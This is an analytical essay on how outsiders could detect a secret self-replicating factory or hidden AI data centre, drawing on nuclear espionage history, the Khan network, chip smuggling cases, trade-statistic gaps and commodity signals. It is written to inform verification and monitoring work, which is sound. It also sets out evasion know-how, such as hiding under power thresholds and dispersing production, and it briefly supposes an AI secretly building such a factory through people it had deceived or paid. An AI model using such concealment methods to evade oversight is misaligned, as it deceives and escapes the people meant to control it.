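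Counting from the start of construction can understate how long a programme stayed secret, because states can do years of research in ordinary laboratories first. Iraq began work on its method of enriching uranium in 1982, nine years before inspectors found the plant. The design work for a seed factory could stay hidden in much the same way.

### Who was looking

The Manhattan Project was probably the largest secret industrial project ever. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how the new town of Los Alamos appeared on no maps and families arrived under code names. Germany never learned how far the Americans had got, but Soviet spies eventually passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The project was equally large in both cases, so the difference was that the Soviet Union had people inside it.

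The Americans knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb, but not how fast. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, intelligence agencies thought 1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, the Manhattan Project's director predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never manage it. The Soviets first tested a bomb in August 1949, and an American aircraft collected fallout from the test a few days later.

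The way the Americans organised their search may be part of the explanation. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Jackson summarises the historian Vince Houghton's argument that American atomic intelligence succeeded against Germany because one general controlled it, and failed against the Soviet Union because nobody had the same control. This compares only two cases, and the Soviet Union was also much harder to get agents into.

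The Chinese silo fields are the best example of detection by outsiders who had no agents. Decker Eveleth, then a student researcher, searched commercial images of China's northern deserts for the inflatable domes that Chinese crews had put over silos at a training site. He found about 120 construction sites near Yumen, some 15 months after work began. Other analysts found a second large field in Xinjiang a month later. Eveleth and these analysts had an earlier example to work from, as do the analysts who track AI data centres.

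It is unclear how much of a secret the silos were. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program* suggests that Washington may have already known about them and kept quiet to protect its sources. China may also have wanted people to see the silos, perhaps so that nobody could tell which ones held missiles. If China did not mind the silos being found, they are weak evidence of how quickly outsiders would find a factory whose owner wanted to hide it.

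### Sites that analysts saw but did not recognise

American U-2 spy planes photographed the building site at Dimona in 1958, but the United States did not identify it as a reactor until late 1960. After hearing of a joint project between Syria and North Korea, American analysts searched images of Syria's eastern desert and found a large unexplained building near the Euphrates. Older images showed that construction had started in 2001. The Syrians had hidden the reactor's distinctive shape behind plain outer walls and a false roof, and outsiders did not learn what the building was until about two years after the analysts found it.

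Intelligence agencies did even worse at detecting Iraq's plant at Tarmiya. In January 1991, at the start of the Gulf War, the American target list contained two Iraqi nuclear sites. Inspectors later identified more than twenty, sixteen of which they called main facilities. Aircraft bombed Tarmiya during the war, but their commanders didn't know what the plant did. It separated uranium isotopes with giant electromagnets, a method that the United States had used in 1945 and then abandoned as wasteful, so analysts were mostly watching for centrifuges.

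Heat from a building may suggest that it is in use without showing what it is for. Winter images of Kangson showed snow melting quickly from the roof of the main hall, which suggested that equipment was running inside. Either a uranium enrichment plant or a workshop making centrifuge parts could have produced that heat, and experts disagreed about which it was for years after the site became public.

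A seed factory would have the same advantage as Tarmiya, but the advantage would be harder to keep. Unlike a reactor, which stops changing once it is built, a seed factory would look stranger every year, giving analysts who had dismissed it new reasons to look again.

### What people and inspectors added

Spies told their governments what a building was for, which photographs taken from the outside rarely revealed. At al-Kibar, Israel obtained photographs from inside the building that showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. American analysts had watched the building from the outside without concluding that it held a reactor.

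Human sources could also confirm each other's reports. The Soviet Union received the design of the American plutonium bomb from two spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. Having two sources mattered because a single report might have been an American deception, and the Soviet scientists in charge had reason to fear execution if their first test failed.

Intercepted messages also helped, though governments say little about them. Deciphered Soviet cables led investigators to Fuchs in 1949, eight years after he began spying. Investigators could then use the cables to learn how the secret had leaked, but it was too late to protect it.

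Defectors revealed some of the longest-kept secrets. In the early 1970s, the Soviet Union began building a biological weapons programme inside an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and medicines. Western governments had suspicions, but they did not understand the programme's scale until one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, about 16 years after it started. It employed tens of thousands of people and had many buildings that satellites could see. A factory that made ordinary machinery as a cover might hide its purpose from satellites at least as well.

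Inspectors can enter buildings, take samples and ask for records. In June 1991, inspectors in Iraq photographed lorries carrying away the magnets from the country's uranium plants while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the programme within days. Samples that inspectors took at Natanz in 2003 contained traces of highly enriched uranium, which Iran had not declared.

Even routine inspections seem to help intelligence agencies. Alex Bollfrass, a political scientist writing in Good Authority, found that intelligence assessments were better when the International Atomic Energy Agency had stricter inspection rules, even if its inspectors checked only the accounts of openly declared plants. In a separate study, Miller argues that a country's secret weapons programme is more likely to be detected if the country also has a civil nuclear energy programme.

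A seed factory would face much less scrutiny. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand an inspection of any site in another member state, even a steelworks, but only if it suspects a breach of that treaty. No treaty provides for inspections of ordinary industrial machinery as such, and steel filings don't reveal a factory's purpose the way uranium particles do.

### How accurate the estimates were

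A few famous failures are a poor guide to how well intelligence agencies usually do, so Miller (2021) scored close to 200 American assessments, written between 1957 and 1966, of whether particular countries wanted nuclear weapons. An assessment counted as correct if it gave an event more than a 50% chance and the event happened within the stated period, usually ten years, or if it gave the event less than a 50% chance and it didn't happen in that time. Miller left out another 54 assessments because words such as "might" made them too vague to score.

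Close to 80% of the assessments were correct. The percentages in the study's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* convert into these counts:

| Assessment | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted that a country would seek weapons, correctly | 14 | 43 |
| Predicted it wrongly (false alarm) | 18 | 8 |
| Predicted that a country would not, correctly | 7 | 92 |
| Predicted that wrongly (miss) | 4 | 13 |
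| Share correct | 49% | 87% |

The improvement came almost entirely from fewer false alarms, as American analysts learned not to suspect countries such as Canada and Belgium. They got no better at identifying the countries that would seek weapons. They missed 4 of 18 such cases (22%) in 1957–58 and 13 of 56 (23%) in 1960–66.

The 87% is also less impressive than it looks, because someone who had predicted in 1960–66 that no country would ever seek weapons would have been right 64% of the time. The assessments beat that, but they judged the same few countries repeatedly, so they are not independent tests. They were also about what governments wanted rather than where their plants were.

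Bollfrass compared American, British, and West and East German intelligence on nuclear programmes, using archives and newly declassified files. American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies got half of theirs wrong. From the 1960s on, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates.

*Misunderestimation* (2006) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It examined 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons, and found that the United States had overestimated their progress much more often than it had underestimated or correctly judged it. Part of the conflict may come from the choice of countries, since a study limited to states that tried leaves out correct judgments that other states were not trying. The period also matters. In Miller's data, false alarms outnumber misses by 18 to 4 in the 1950s,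 but misses outnumber false alarms by 13 to 8 in the 1960s.

Bollfrass also found that agencies' estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex programmes, apparently because collecting more information did not make up for the complexity. Estimates were also less accurate for programmes that imported a lot, even though imports leave records. These results concern how well agencies judged a programme's progress, so they don't mean that large programmes were harder to notice. But an agency that knew about a seed factory might still badly misjudge how fast it was growing.

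Miller attributes the improvement after 1958 to learning from early failures. In January 1961, officials reviewing the failure to detect Israel's programme in time called for more intelligence collection, more sharing between agencies and better reporting on motives. America's first spy satellites started work just before the improvement, but they seem an unlikely cause. They concentrated on China, India, Israel, Taiwan and North Korea, while the assessments improved most for Japan and for allies in Europe.

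Nobody has had a chance to learn from failing to detect a seed factory. Analysts looking for the first one would therefore be more like those of 1957, when 39% of American assessments were correct, than those of 1966.

### Programmes missing from the record

The table of cases can include only sites that somebody eventually found. Suppose states build ten secret plants and outsiders find five of them, after an average of three years. The table would show an average delay of three years, even though the other five plants were never found.

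For nuclear weapons this bias is probably modest. A bomb test is hard to hide, and governments have fallen, lost wars or confessed, which has let outsiders check what they had missed. South Africa, long suspected of building bombs, announced in 1993 that it had built six and taken them apart. Any large plants still undiscovered would have to belong to a state that has never tested a weapon, lost control of its archives or had an insider reveal them.

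The Iraqi case still suggests that the typical delay is an underestimate. Inspectors found Tarmiya because Iraq invaded Kuwait, lost the war and had to let them in. If Iraq had not invaded, the plant might have run for several more years, and the table would list a longer delay for it or omit it entirely.

False alarms distort the record in the other direction, because people remember the plants that agencies found and forget the ones they wrongly suspected. In 1998, American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. Inspectors went there in May 1999 and found empty tunnels. Iraq's supposed weapons in 2003 are the exception, remembered because a war followed.

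Across both periods in Miller's data, nearly a third of the predictions that a country would seek weapons (26 of 83) were wrong. An agency that warned of a secret seed factory might have a similar record, and it would have to persuade governments that this warning was correct. If it waited until it was nearly certain, it would raise fewer false alarms but give its warnings later.

### A factory with few people to betray it

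An automated factory needs no construction crews, so outsiders could not monitor it by tracking workers, as they have at other secret sites. It would also have no builders carrying phones, commuting or telling relatives about the job. When Iran built a new centrifuge hall inside a mountain at Natanz, satellites could not see into it. Defense One (2021) reported that analysts at Stanford instead used software to track the construction workers, and estimated that the hall was 18 to 24 months from completion.

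But most of the Manhattan Project's workers could not have betrayed very much, because they did not know what they were making. Historians have identified four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, where people did know. If Los Alamos had an average of 3,000 staff for two and a half years, that is roughly one spy for every 2,000 years of work. At that rate, the chance that a project with n insiders has at least one spy within t years is

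1 − e^(−nt/2000).

| Insiders | Chance of a spy within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 7% | 22% |
| 500 | 53% | 92% |
| 3,000 | 99% | Almost 100% |

These numbers are very rough. The Soviet Union was an ally at the time and had many admirers among young scientists, so its agents had an unusually easy job. But the four are only the spies historians know about, and the rate leaves out defectors and people who talk by accident.

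How long a project would stay secret depends on how many people understand it, and automation reduces that number less than it reduces the workforce. A state with a secret factory would still have officials who approved it, engineers who designed the seed, guards, and suppliers of whatever the factory could not make. Keeping that group to 50 people would be hard. A project with 500 insiders would probably have a spy within three years, even if few of them ever visited the site. An AI acting alone might have hardly any insiders apart from people it had deceived or paid, who might not know what they were part of.

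Proposals for policing AI agreements already rely on some people knowing about any secret project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests protected channels for whistleblowers, sting operations against people willing to join or supply such a project, and lie detection in interviews with officials likely to know of one, though the lie detection would need research first. All three could also work against a state's secret seed factory, because they target the people who plan and supply it.

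Hacking a factory's software could reveal some of what workers used to. A machinist who informs may know about only one workshop, but an intruder in the control system could see every drawing, order and production count. The Stuxnet malware, which became public in 2010, had reached the equipment that controlled the centrifuges at Natanz, so even a plant with isolated computers can be hacked. A factory that took instructions from a distant data centre would also need a communications link, which others could look for. But an intruder would first have to know that the factory existed, whereas a worker could approach a foreign government that had never heard of it.

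### How long a secret data centre could last

A large data centre is perhaps the closest thing today to an automated factory, since it uses a lot of power and needs few people. Several groups have studied how well a state could hide one, usually to see whether countries could cheat on an agreement to limit AI. Their published estimates mostly cover how large a data centre could be hidden, rather than for how long.

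*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. The last column converts the electrical power to an equivalent seed factory that doubles every year and uses 1.1 kilowatts per tonne.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible clue | Without deliberate hiding | Seed factory with the same power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
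| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Very large cooling plant | Detectable | 90,000–120,000 tonnes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building | Mostly detectable | 9,000 tonnes |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket | Difficult | 900 tonnes |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | None: it fits in a 12-metre container | Hardly possible | 90 tonnes |

The 10 MW limit is based on a single test of software that classifies satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to find data centres below the limit. They think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents even if the owner deliberately hid the site, but they do not rule it out.

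That range fits fairly well with the earlier guess that outsiders would recognise an undisguised factory at about 100 MW. A factory would be harder to hide than a data centre of the same power, because it also has to dig ore, pile up waste and add buildings. A data centre can sit inside an existing warehouse and look the same for years.

The power supply may not reveal a data centre either. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, and note that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A state could perhaps run a secret site from a similar reactor without using the public grid. They also cite an Epoch AI estimate that the amount of computing chips can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, computing that takes 10 MW today would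 take about 1 MW in five years, so a data centre with a fixed computing capacity gets easier to hide over time. A seed factory does not benefit from a similar trend, because melting steel takes nearly as much energy as it did before.

Analysts can also trace where the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have a known corporate owner. They expect that many of the others could be traced, leaving about a million, which is a rough upper limit for the largest hidden cluster. Some chips do escape tracking through smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a central figure of 660,000. Indictments and news investigations accounted for fewer than half of that central figure.

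*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding records from the companies that supply data centres with other specialised equipment. It also proposes that inspectors check building plans for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. A seed factory leaves much less of this kind of evidence, since it makes most of its own equipment after the first few tonnes.

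The estimate closest to a length of time comes from *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which describes an AI Futures Project scenario where the United States and China agree to put all AI chips under joint control. The project's forecasters think the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a government that cheated by hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage.

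The decade is how long the project would have to stay hidden, not a forecast of how long it could. The figure assumes that inspectors control every new chip, so the secret project can't grow. It also assumes that computing power is the main driver of AI progress and that not too many of the improvements made elsewhere leak to the project. In one version, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents while the world has 200 million. To be cautious, the forecasters also assume that nobody finds the project once it has started, although they think discovery would be very likely at that size. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

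Ten years is a long time to stay hidden by historical standards. No site in the table is known to have stayed hidden from other governments for that long, and only Kangson stayed hidden from the public for that long. But the Soviet biological programme hid its scale for longer, so a secret data centre might too, particularly if few people knew about it.

The ten-year figure does not apply to a seed factory, because the calculation holds only if the hidden project cannot make more chips. A seed factory that doubled every year would be about 1,000 times larger after ten years, and a site that began at 10 MW would be using about 10 GW.

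## Watching purchases, trade flows and commodity prices

A secret factory has to buy whatever it can't make, and each purchase creates records that its owner doesn't control. Suppliers sometimes report odd orders, and they must apply for an export licence and name the buyer if the goods are on a government's control list. Company and shipping records may show that the buyer has no premises big enough for what it ordered. Economists can look for gaps between one country's recorded exports and its partner's recorded imports. If a metal's price rises or its stocks fall for no known reason, somebody may be buying more of it than the statistics show.

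### The Khan network

The longest test of these methods is the network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, his country began building a uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. Pakistan could not buy complete centrifuges, so Khan bought parts and machinery, mostly in Europe and through middlemen.

Many of the parts had ordinary uses. Inverters, for example, supply alternating current at an adjustable frequency to drive motors in centrifuge plants and many other factories. Britain discovered that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters from the British operations of an American firm, Emerson Electric. The British issued a diplomatic warning in November 1978, but documents discussed by the Wilson Center suggest that it was too weak and came too late. A month later, the CIA reported that Pakistan might succeed in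 getting the main components it still lacked. According to the National Security Archive, American officials had realised only in 1978 how quickly Pakistan was moving.

Khan later used the same suppliers to sell enrichment technology to other countries. Much of what outsiders know about these sales comes from his associate B. S. A. Tahir, a Dubai businessman whom the Malaysian police questioned. Tahir had reasons to play down his own part, and the police had reasons to protect Malaysia's reputation. According to Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), Tahir shipped two containers of used centrifuges to Iran in 1994 or 1995, and the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases.

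Libya approached Khan in 1997. It wanted a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which meant buying or making about a million parts, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?*. Khan's network had many of the parts made at a new factory in Shah Alam, Malaysia, with a permanent staff of about 30. The factory bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, in grades that no government controlled. Its staff thought they were making parts for the oil and gas industry. The network's consultant there, Urs Tinner, took back the drawings for each part once it was finished and deleted the copies on the factory's computer.

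The factory sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The CIA had been tracking Khan since the late 1990s, according to Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb*, and apparently had a source inside his network. Frontline World reports that the agency had also penetrated the factory, and that spy satellites followed the last shipment to Dubai. Somebody there relabelled it "used machinery" and put it on a German-owned ship, the BBC China. On 4 October 2003, Italian authorities stopped the ship at Taranto and removed five containers bound for Libya.

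The police list of the containers' contents totals about 25,400 parts, or 2.5% of the million that Libya needed, including 2,208 centrifuge casings, enough for about a fifth of the plant. Tahir said that other equipment on the same ship went on to Libya, and that another shipment, of electrical cabinets and voltage regulators, arrived unhindered after the seizure. Police later found a system for operating 1,000 centrifuges in a raid in Johannesburg, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

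After Libya gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003, inspectors found that American analysts had been fairly accurate about what nuclear equipment Libya had, but had overestimated how soon it could make a bomb. Analysts tracing a seed factory's purchases might make a similar mistake, since a list of machines doesn't show how well they work together or how fast they are multiplying.

The seizure came about six years after Libya's first approach and ten months after the Malaysian factory's first shipment. By then, Khan had been buying or selling nuclear equipment for more than 25 years. Western governments had many leads in that time but did not shut the network down.

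Investigators could trace the purchases well once they knew where to look. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* matches a delivery note for a 2.3-metre aluminium tube to the two centrifuge casings that the factory made from each tube. Without that knowledge, even the finished parts were hard to identify. Malaysian nuclear experts who studied photographs of the seized cargo could not confirm that the parts belonged to centrifuges.

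### Iraq's aluminium tubes

American analysts were much less cautious about Iraq. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and they obtained samples when officials abroad seized a shipment. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were more likely meant for artillery rockets, because Iraq had used tubes of the same size and alloy in its 81-millimetre rockets and had told inspectors so in 1996.

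The CIA inferred from the size of Iraq's order for aluminium tubes that it was planning a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003). The tubes would have been enough for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, about ten times as many as Iraq would have needed to make one bomb a year. The Energy Department's experts pointed out that a real centrifuge programme would also need hundreds of thousands of other specialised parts. Nobody had seen Iraq trying to buy them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*.

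The CIA and its allies also thought the tubes were too expensive and too well made for rockets. Brookings reported a simpler explanation from engineers outside the agency, who said that unskilled designers copying a foreign rocket might insist on high-quality tubes because they did not know which details mattered. A CIA officer suggested looking up the dimensions of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency decided it did not need them.

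In October 2002, largely because of the tubes, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no such programme and concluded that the tubes were for rockets. Some engineers had apparently asked for tight specifications to impress their superiors or avoid blame.

A useful test, based on the Energy Department's argument about missing parts, is whether a single firm buys every kind of equipment a centrifuge plant needs. Suppose there are five kinds, and an ordinary engineering firm has a one-in-ten chance of buying each in a given year. One such purchase is weak evidence of a centrifuge plant, but only one ordinary firm in 100,000 would buy all five that year if the purchases were independent. The real share would be higher, because firms that buy one kind of specialised equipment often need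 others.

This test is harder to apply to a seed factory, because mining and metal companies routinely buy diggers, furnaces, machine tools and robots. Very few also buy chip-making equipment, so buying both would be more suspicious. Analysts might also notice a company that bought a lot of industrial equipment for years without selling anything.

### Smuggled chips and sanctions

Investigators have recently had a chance to trace purchases of AI chips, whose export to China is restricted. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the largest case so far. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, and that many of them then went to China in unmarked boxes. They say at least $510 million of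 servers went there in about three weeks of 2025.

The alleged smugglers filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. Before a visit by government inspectors, they used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers so they could move them. Prosecutors made the charges public in March 2026, about two years after the scheme began. One of the three defendants pleaded guilty that October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

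Other cases have followed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against a businessman who allegedly smuggled goods using false paperwork and shipments through third countries. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the United States is extending licence requirements for advanced chips to five more countries, with some exceptions.

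Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China have risen a great deal. In October 2023, the think tank CNAS (2023) thought smugglers could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year. CNAS (2025) later estimated about 140,000 for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the number at 169,000 in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025.

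Epoch AI estimated the computing power smuggled into China up to the end of 2025 in two ways. The first starts with known cases of chips leaving legitimate suppliers and adjusts for undetected cases, which gives 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each probably sells, which gives 700,000. The two estimates are reasonably close, but the first depends on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80%. Its central guess of 25% is based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

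A seed factory's buyers might be harder to catch than chip smugglers. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers there advertise, which helped reporters find dozens of them. A secret factory would use the chips it bought, so it would have no reason to advertise.

The factory would also need fewer chips than smugglers have already moved. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case. At the earlier, very uncertain estimate of 250 chips per 10,000 tonnes of factory, those chips would be enough for 3.2 million tonnes of machinery. A factory of that size would be 12 doublings from matching the world's machinery.

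Evasion of the sanctions on Russia showed up much faster. After Western governments restricted exports to Russia in 2022, Western exports to nearby countries such as Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Armenia rose several-fold. The jump appeared in ordinary trade statistics within months, and it stood out because these economies were too small to need so many extra goods. Kyrgyzstan is a well-known route for such trade, and UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, uses its "grey re-exports" as a case study in measuring illicit flows. But noticing the trade did not stop it, and Western electronics kept turning up in Russian weapons.

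### Comparing both sides' customs records

Every legal export should appear twice in trade statistics, once in the seller's records and once in the buyer's. The IMF's *The Use of Mirror Data by Customs Administrations* describes how customs services compare the two for the same product and period. If one country records exporting $100 million of machine tools to a neighbour that records only $60 million arriving, somebody may have diverted or misdeclared the rest. The method is still widely used, for example in Global Financial Integrity's *Trade-Related Illicit Financial Flows in the Western Hemisphere (2013–2022)* (2026).

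Honest trade also produces mismatches. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, while exporters don't. ICTD, a research centre on taxation, describes a shipment that leaves in one year and arrives in the next, and Zambian copper bound for Albania that the owner resells to a buyer in Belgium while it is in transit. Hummels and Lugovskyy tested the records of 17,790 pairs of countries and found them too full of errors to track even changes in freight costs.

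The gaps contain some information, because they tend to be larger for goods with higher tariffs, where traders have more reason to cheat. But Tax Justice Network's *Trade estimates* advises against using them to judge the scale of illicit trade and says they may be suitable only for a first selection of what to audit. Nobody can give a reliable error rate for the method, since that would require a complete list of illicit shipments to check it against.

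As a rough example, an analyst who compares one country's records with those of 20 partners, for 5,000 kinds of goods, has 100,000 pairs of figures. If 2% of them disagree badly for innocent reasons, the analyst has to investigate 2,000 false alarms to find perhaps one secret factory.

Worldwide totals for recorded exports and imports match fairly well. From 2002 to 2006 they differed by 0.2 to 0.6% of their combined value, according to the Financial Transparency Coalition's *Are Bilateral Trade Statistics Unreliable?*. Goods exports are now about $25 trillion a year, so a gap of the same proportion would be $100 billion to $300 billion, or 40 to 120 times everything the company in the Super Micro case bought over two years. That scheme may not even have caused a mismatch on its first leg, because the servers did arrive in the country where they were supposed to go.

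### When the growth would move markets

A factory that bought all its metal would eventually buy enough to affect world markets. An industry of mass m growing at rate g needs f × g × m of a material each year, where f is the fraction of its machinery made of that material. The table is for an industry that doubles every year and whose machinery is 80% steel and 5% copper. It compares the industry's annual needs with what the world produces each year: 1.85 billion tonnes of steel, about 28 million tonnes of refined copper and, very roughly, ten million advanced AI chips.

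| Machinery | Steel per year (share of world output) | Copper per year (share) | AI chips per year (share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tonnes | 55,000 tonnes (0.003%) | 3,500 tonnes (0.01%) | 1,700 (0.02%) |
| 1 million tonnes | 550,000 tonnes (0.03%) | 35,000 tonnes (0.1%) | 17,000 (0.2%) |
| 1 Gt | 550 million tonnes (30%) | 35 million tonnes (125%) | 17 million (170%) |

The factory would still be a minor customer in all three markets at a million tonnes, but at a billion tonnes it would need more copper and more AI chips than the world now makes.

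Its demand would stand out somewhere between those sizes, once it exceeded each market's normal fluctuations. World steel output fell by 2% in 2025, so a change of that size is not unusual. Copper supply and demand commonly differ by a few hundred thousand tonnes a year, or 1 to 2%. The AI chip market is growing so fast that even 10% extra demand might not surprise anyone.

| Market | Normal fluctuation | Size at which the factory's demand exceeds it | Doublings from 1 tonne | Doublings left to 13 Gt |
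|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 2% | 16 million tonnes | 23.9 | 9.7 |
| AI chips | 10% | 58 million tonnes | 25.8 | 7.8 |
| Steel | 2% | 67 million tonnes | 26.0 | 7.6 |

A 10,000-tonne seed would reach the copper threshold after 10.7 doublings and the steel threshold after 12.7. Satellite analysts might recognise an undisguised factory at around 90,000 tonnes, more than seven doublings before it disturbed the copper market. World commodity markets would therefore give a late warning, useful mainly if the owner had hidden the site.

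Prices are a little more sensitive to extra demand than quantities are, because mines can't expand quickly and buyers can't easily do without copper. Suppose a 1% rise in demand pushes the copper price up by 5% in the short run. Extra demand of 2% would then raise the price by 10%, but it often moves that much for other reasons. Traders would probably attribute the rise to data centres, electric cars or a strike at a mine. Those explanations would fit less well each year as the unexplained demand grew from 2% to 4%, 8% and 16% of the market.

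If the factory doubled every five weeks, its copper demand would pass 2% of world output when the factory reached about 1.6 million tonnes. The remaining 13 doublings would take only 15 months, and official statistics might take several of those months to appear.

The factory's growth would be noticeable much earlier in a smaller market. In a country that normally uses a million tonnes of steel a year, a 36,000-tonne factory would raise demand by 2%. In China, the factory could grow to 35 million tonnes before its demand equalled 2% of the country's steel output. Building in China instead of the small country would therefore let the owner hide almost ten more doublings.

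A single order for the most specialised equipment is enough to attract attention. If ASML makes 48 EUV machines a year, one machine is about 2% of world supply, and the company knows every customer. A secret factory that wanted to make its own advanced chips would have to avoid detection by ASML long before it bought enough metal for traders to notice.

### A factory that buys nothing

Higher closure delays the market signal because the factory buys less. If it made 96% of each material it needed and bought the other 4%, its purchases would be 25 times smaller, and it would reach every threshold in the table 4.6 doublings later. With full closure, it would have no suppliers to watch and would never reach the thresholds.

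Libya tried a small version of this. It planned a workshop called Machine Shop 1001 to make the centrifuge parts it could not get from abroad. But the workshop needed a lathe from Spain and a furnace from Italy, and seven or eight Libyan technicians went to Spain to learn to use the lathe. One of Khan's middlemen tried and failed to buy pipes for it in South Africa, although Libya had already paid. Making its own parts would have spared Libya thousands of small orders, but it first had to place a few large ones that attracted more attention. A seed factory would have the same difficulty at the beginning, since somebody has to buy or build the seed.

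After that, the factory would have to mine and refine its own metal. At 200 tonnes of rock per tonne of copper, a million-tonne factory would dig up nearly 7 million tonnes of rock a year for copper alone, leaving pits and waste heaps visible in satellite images. A factory that bought its copper would begin to disturb the market at 16 million tonnes. A self-sufficient factory of that size would produce a little under half as much copper as Escondida in Chile, the world's largest copper mine.

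An owner who wanted to stay hidden might therefore do better to buy metal at first. A million-tonne factory that doubled annually would need about 76 lorry loads of metal and other finished materials a day, compared with 950 if it brought in raw material by road. Its copper would cost several hundred million dollars a year, a large but unremarkable sum for an industrial company. The suppliers would know the delivery address, so the owner would need a believable business to explain the orders.

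A state could avoid foreign suppliers by taking the metal from its own mines and steelworks. If those were already running at full capacity, its exports would fall or its other industries would run short. Foreign customers would notice the missing exports, though they might blame a strike or a new trade policy.

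## Underground and dispersed production

Since the Second World War, governments have put factories inside mountains or split them into many small plants, mostly because they feared bombers. This can conceal a factory, so that an enemy doesn't know where it is or what it does. It can also protect the factory, so that an enemy who knows both still can't destroy it. Germany's submarine pens were protected but not concealed. Allied crews knew where they were, but Allied bombs did not get through the 12-foot concrete roofs, according to *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1945), a summary by the American team that studied the bombing's results.

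A secret seed factory would need to stay hidden for most of its growth. Protection would matter only after someone had found the factory, but it might then allow time for the last few doublings.

### Germany scatters its aircraft factories

In February 1944, after several days of raids deep inside the country, Germany ordered its whole aircraft industry to disperse. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) describes a plan to split 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones, of which about 300 were in use when the war ended. Engine makers spread their production from 51 plants to 249 locations between April and August.

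Dispersal concealed production fairly well. Allied intelligence on the German aircraft industry was reasonably good through 1943, but analysts then lost track of many important plants. They estimated German output for 1944 at 22,440 aircraft, while German records show 39,807 deliveries. Dispersal was only part of the reason, since analysts also misread aerial photographs and trusted unreliable sources.

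The real error may have been smaller. A blog post, *Allied Bombing and German Aircraft* (2015), points out that the American team could not account for 17,000 of the aircraft when it compared deliveries with losses, and suggests that German officials inflated their figures. If none of those 17,000 existed, the true total was about 22,800, almost exactly the Allied estimate. Some of them probably did exist, because crashes in training and aircraft abandoned for lack of fuel could also have gone unrecorded. But the discrepancy still weakens the best-known evidence that dispersing an industry can hide its size.

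The most successful sites were small wooden factories in forests. One at Horgau, near Augsburg, had 21 buildings and 845 workers who made wings, noses and tails for the Me 262 jet fighter. The Allies never discovered the exact location of any of these plants. They did notice the Germans using a motorway as a runway, and their fighters destroyed many finished jets parked beside it. But the plants operated only in the last months of the war, so nobody knows how long they would have stayed hidden.

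The Survey estimated that bombing and dispersal kept Germany from making about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, a period in which it reported making 53,000. About half of the loss came from bomb damage to airframe plants and the other half from dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. On those figures, Germany lost about 13% of its potential output to dispersal. The Survey thought it would probably have lost at least as much if it had left the plants where they were.

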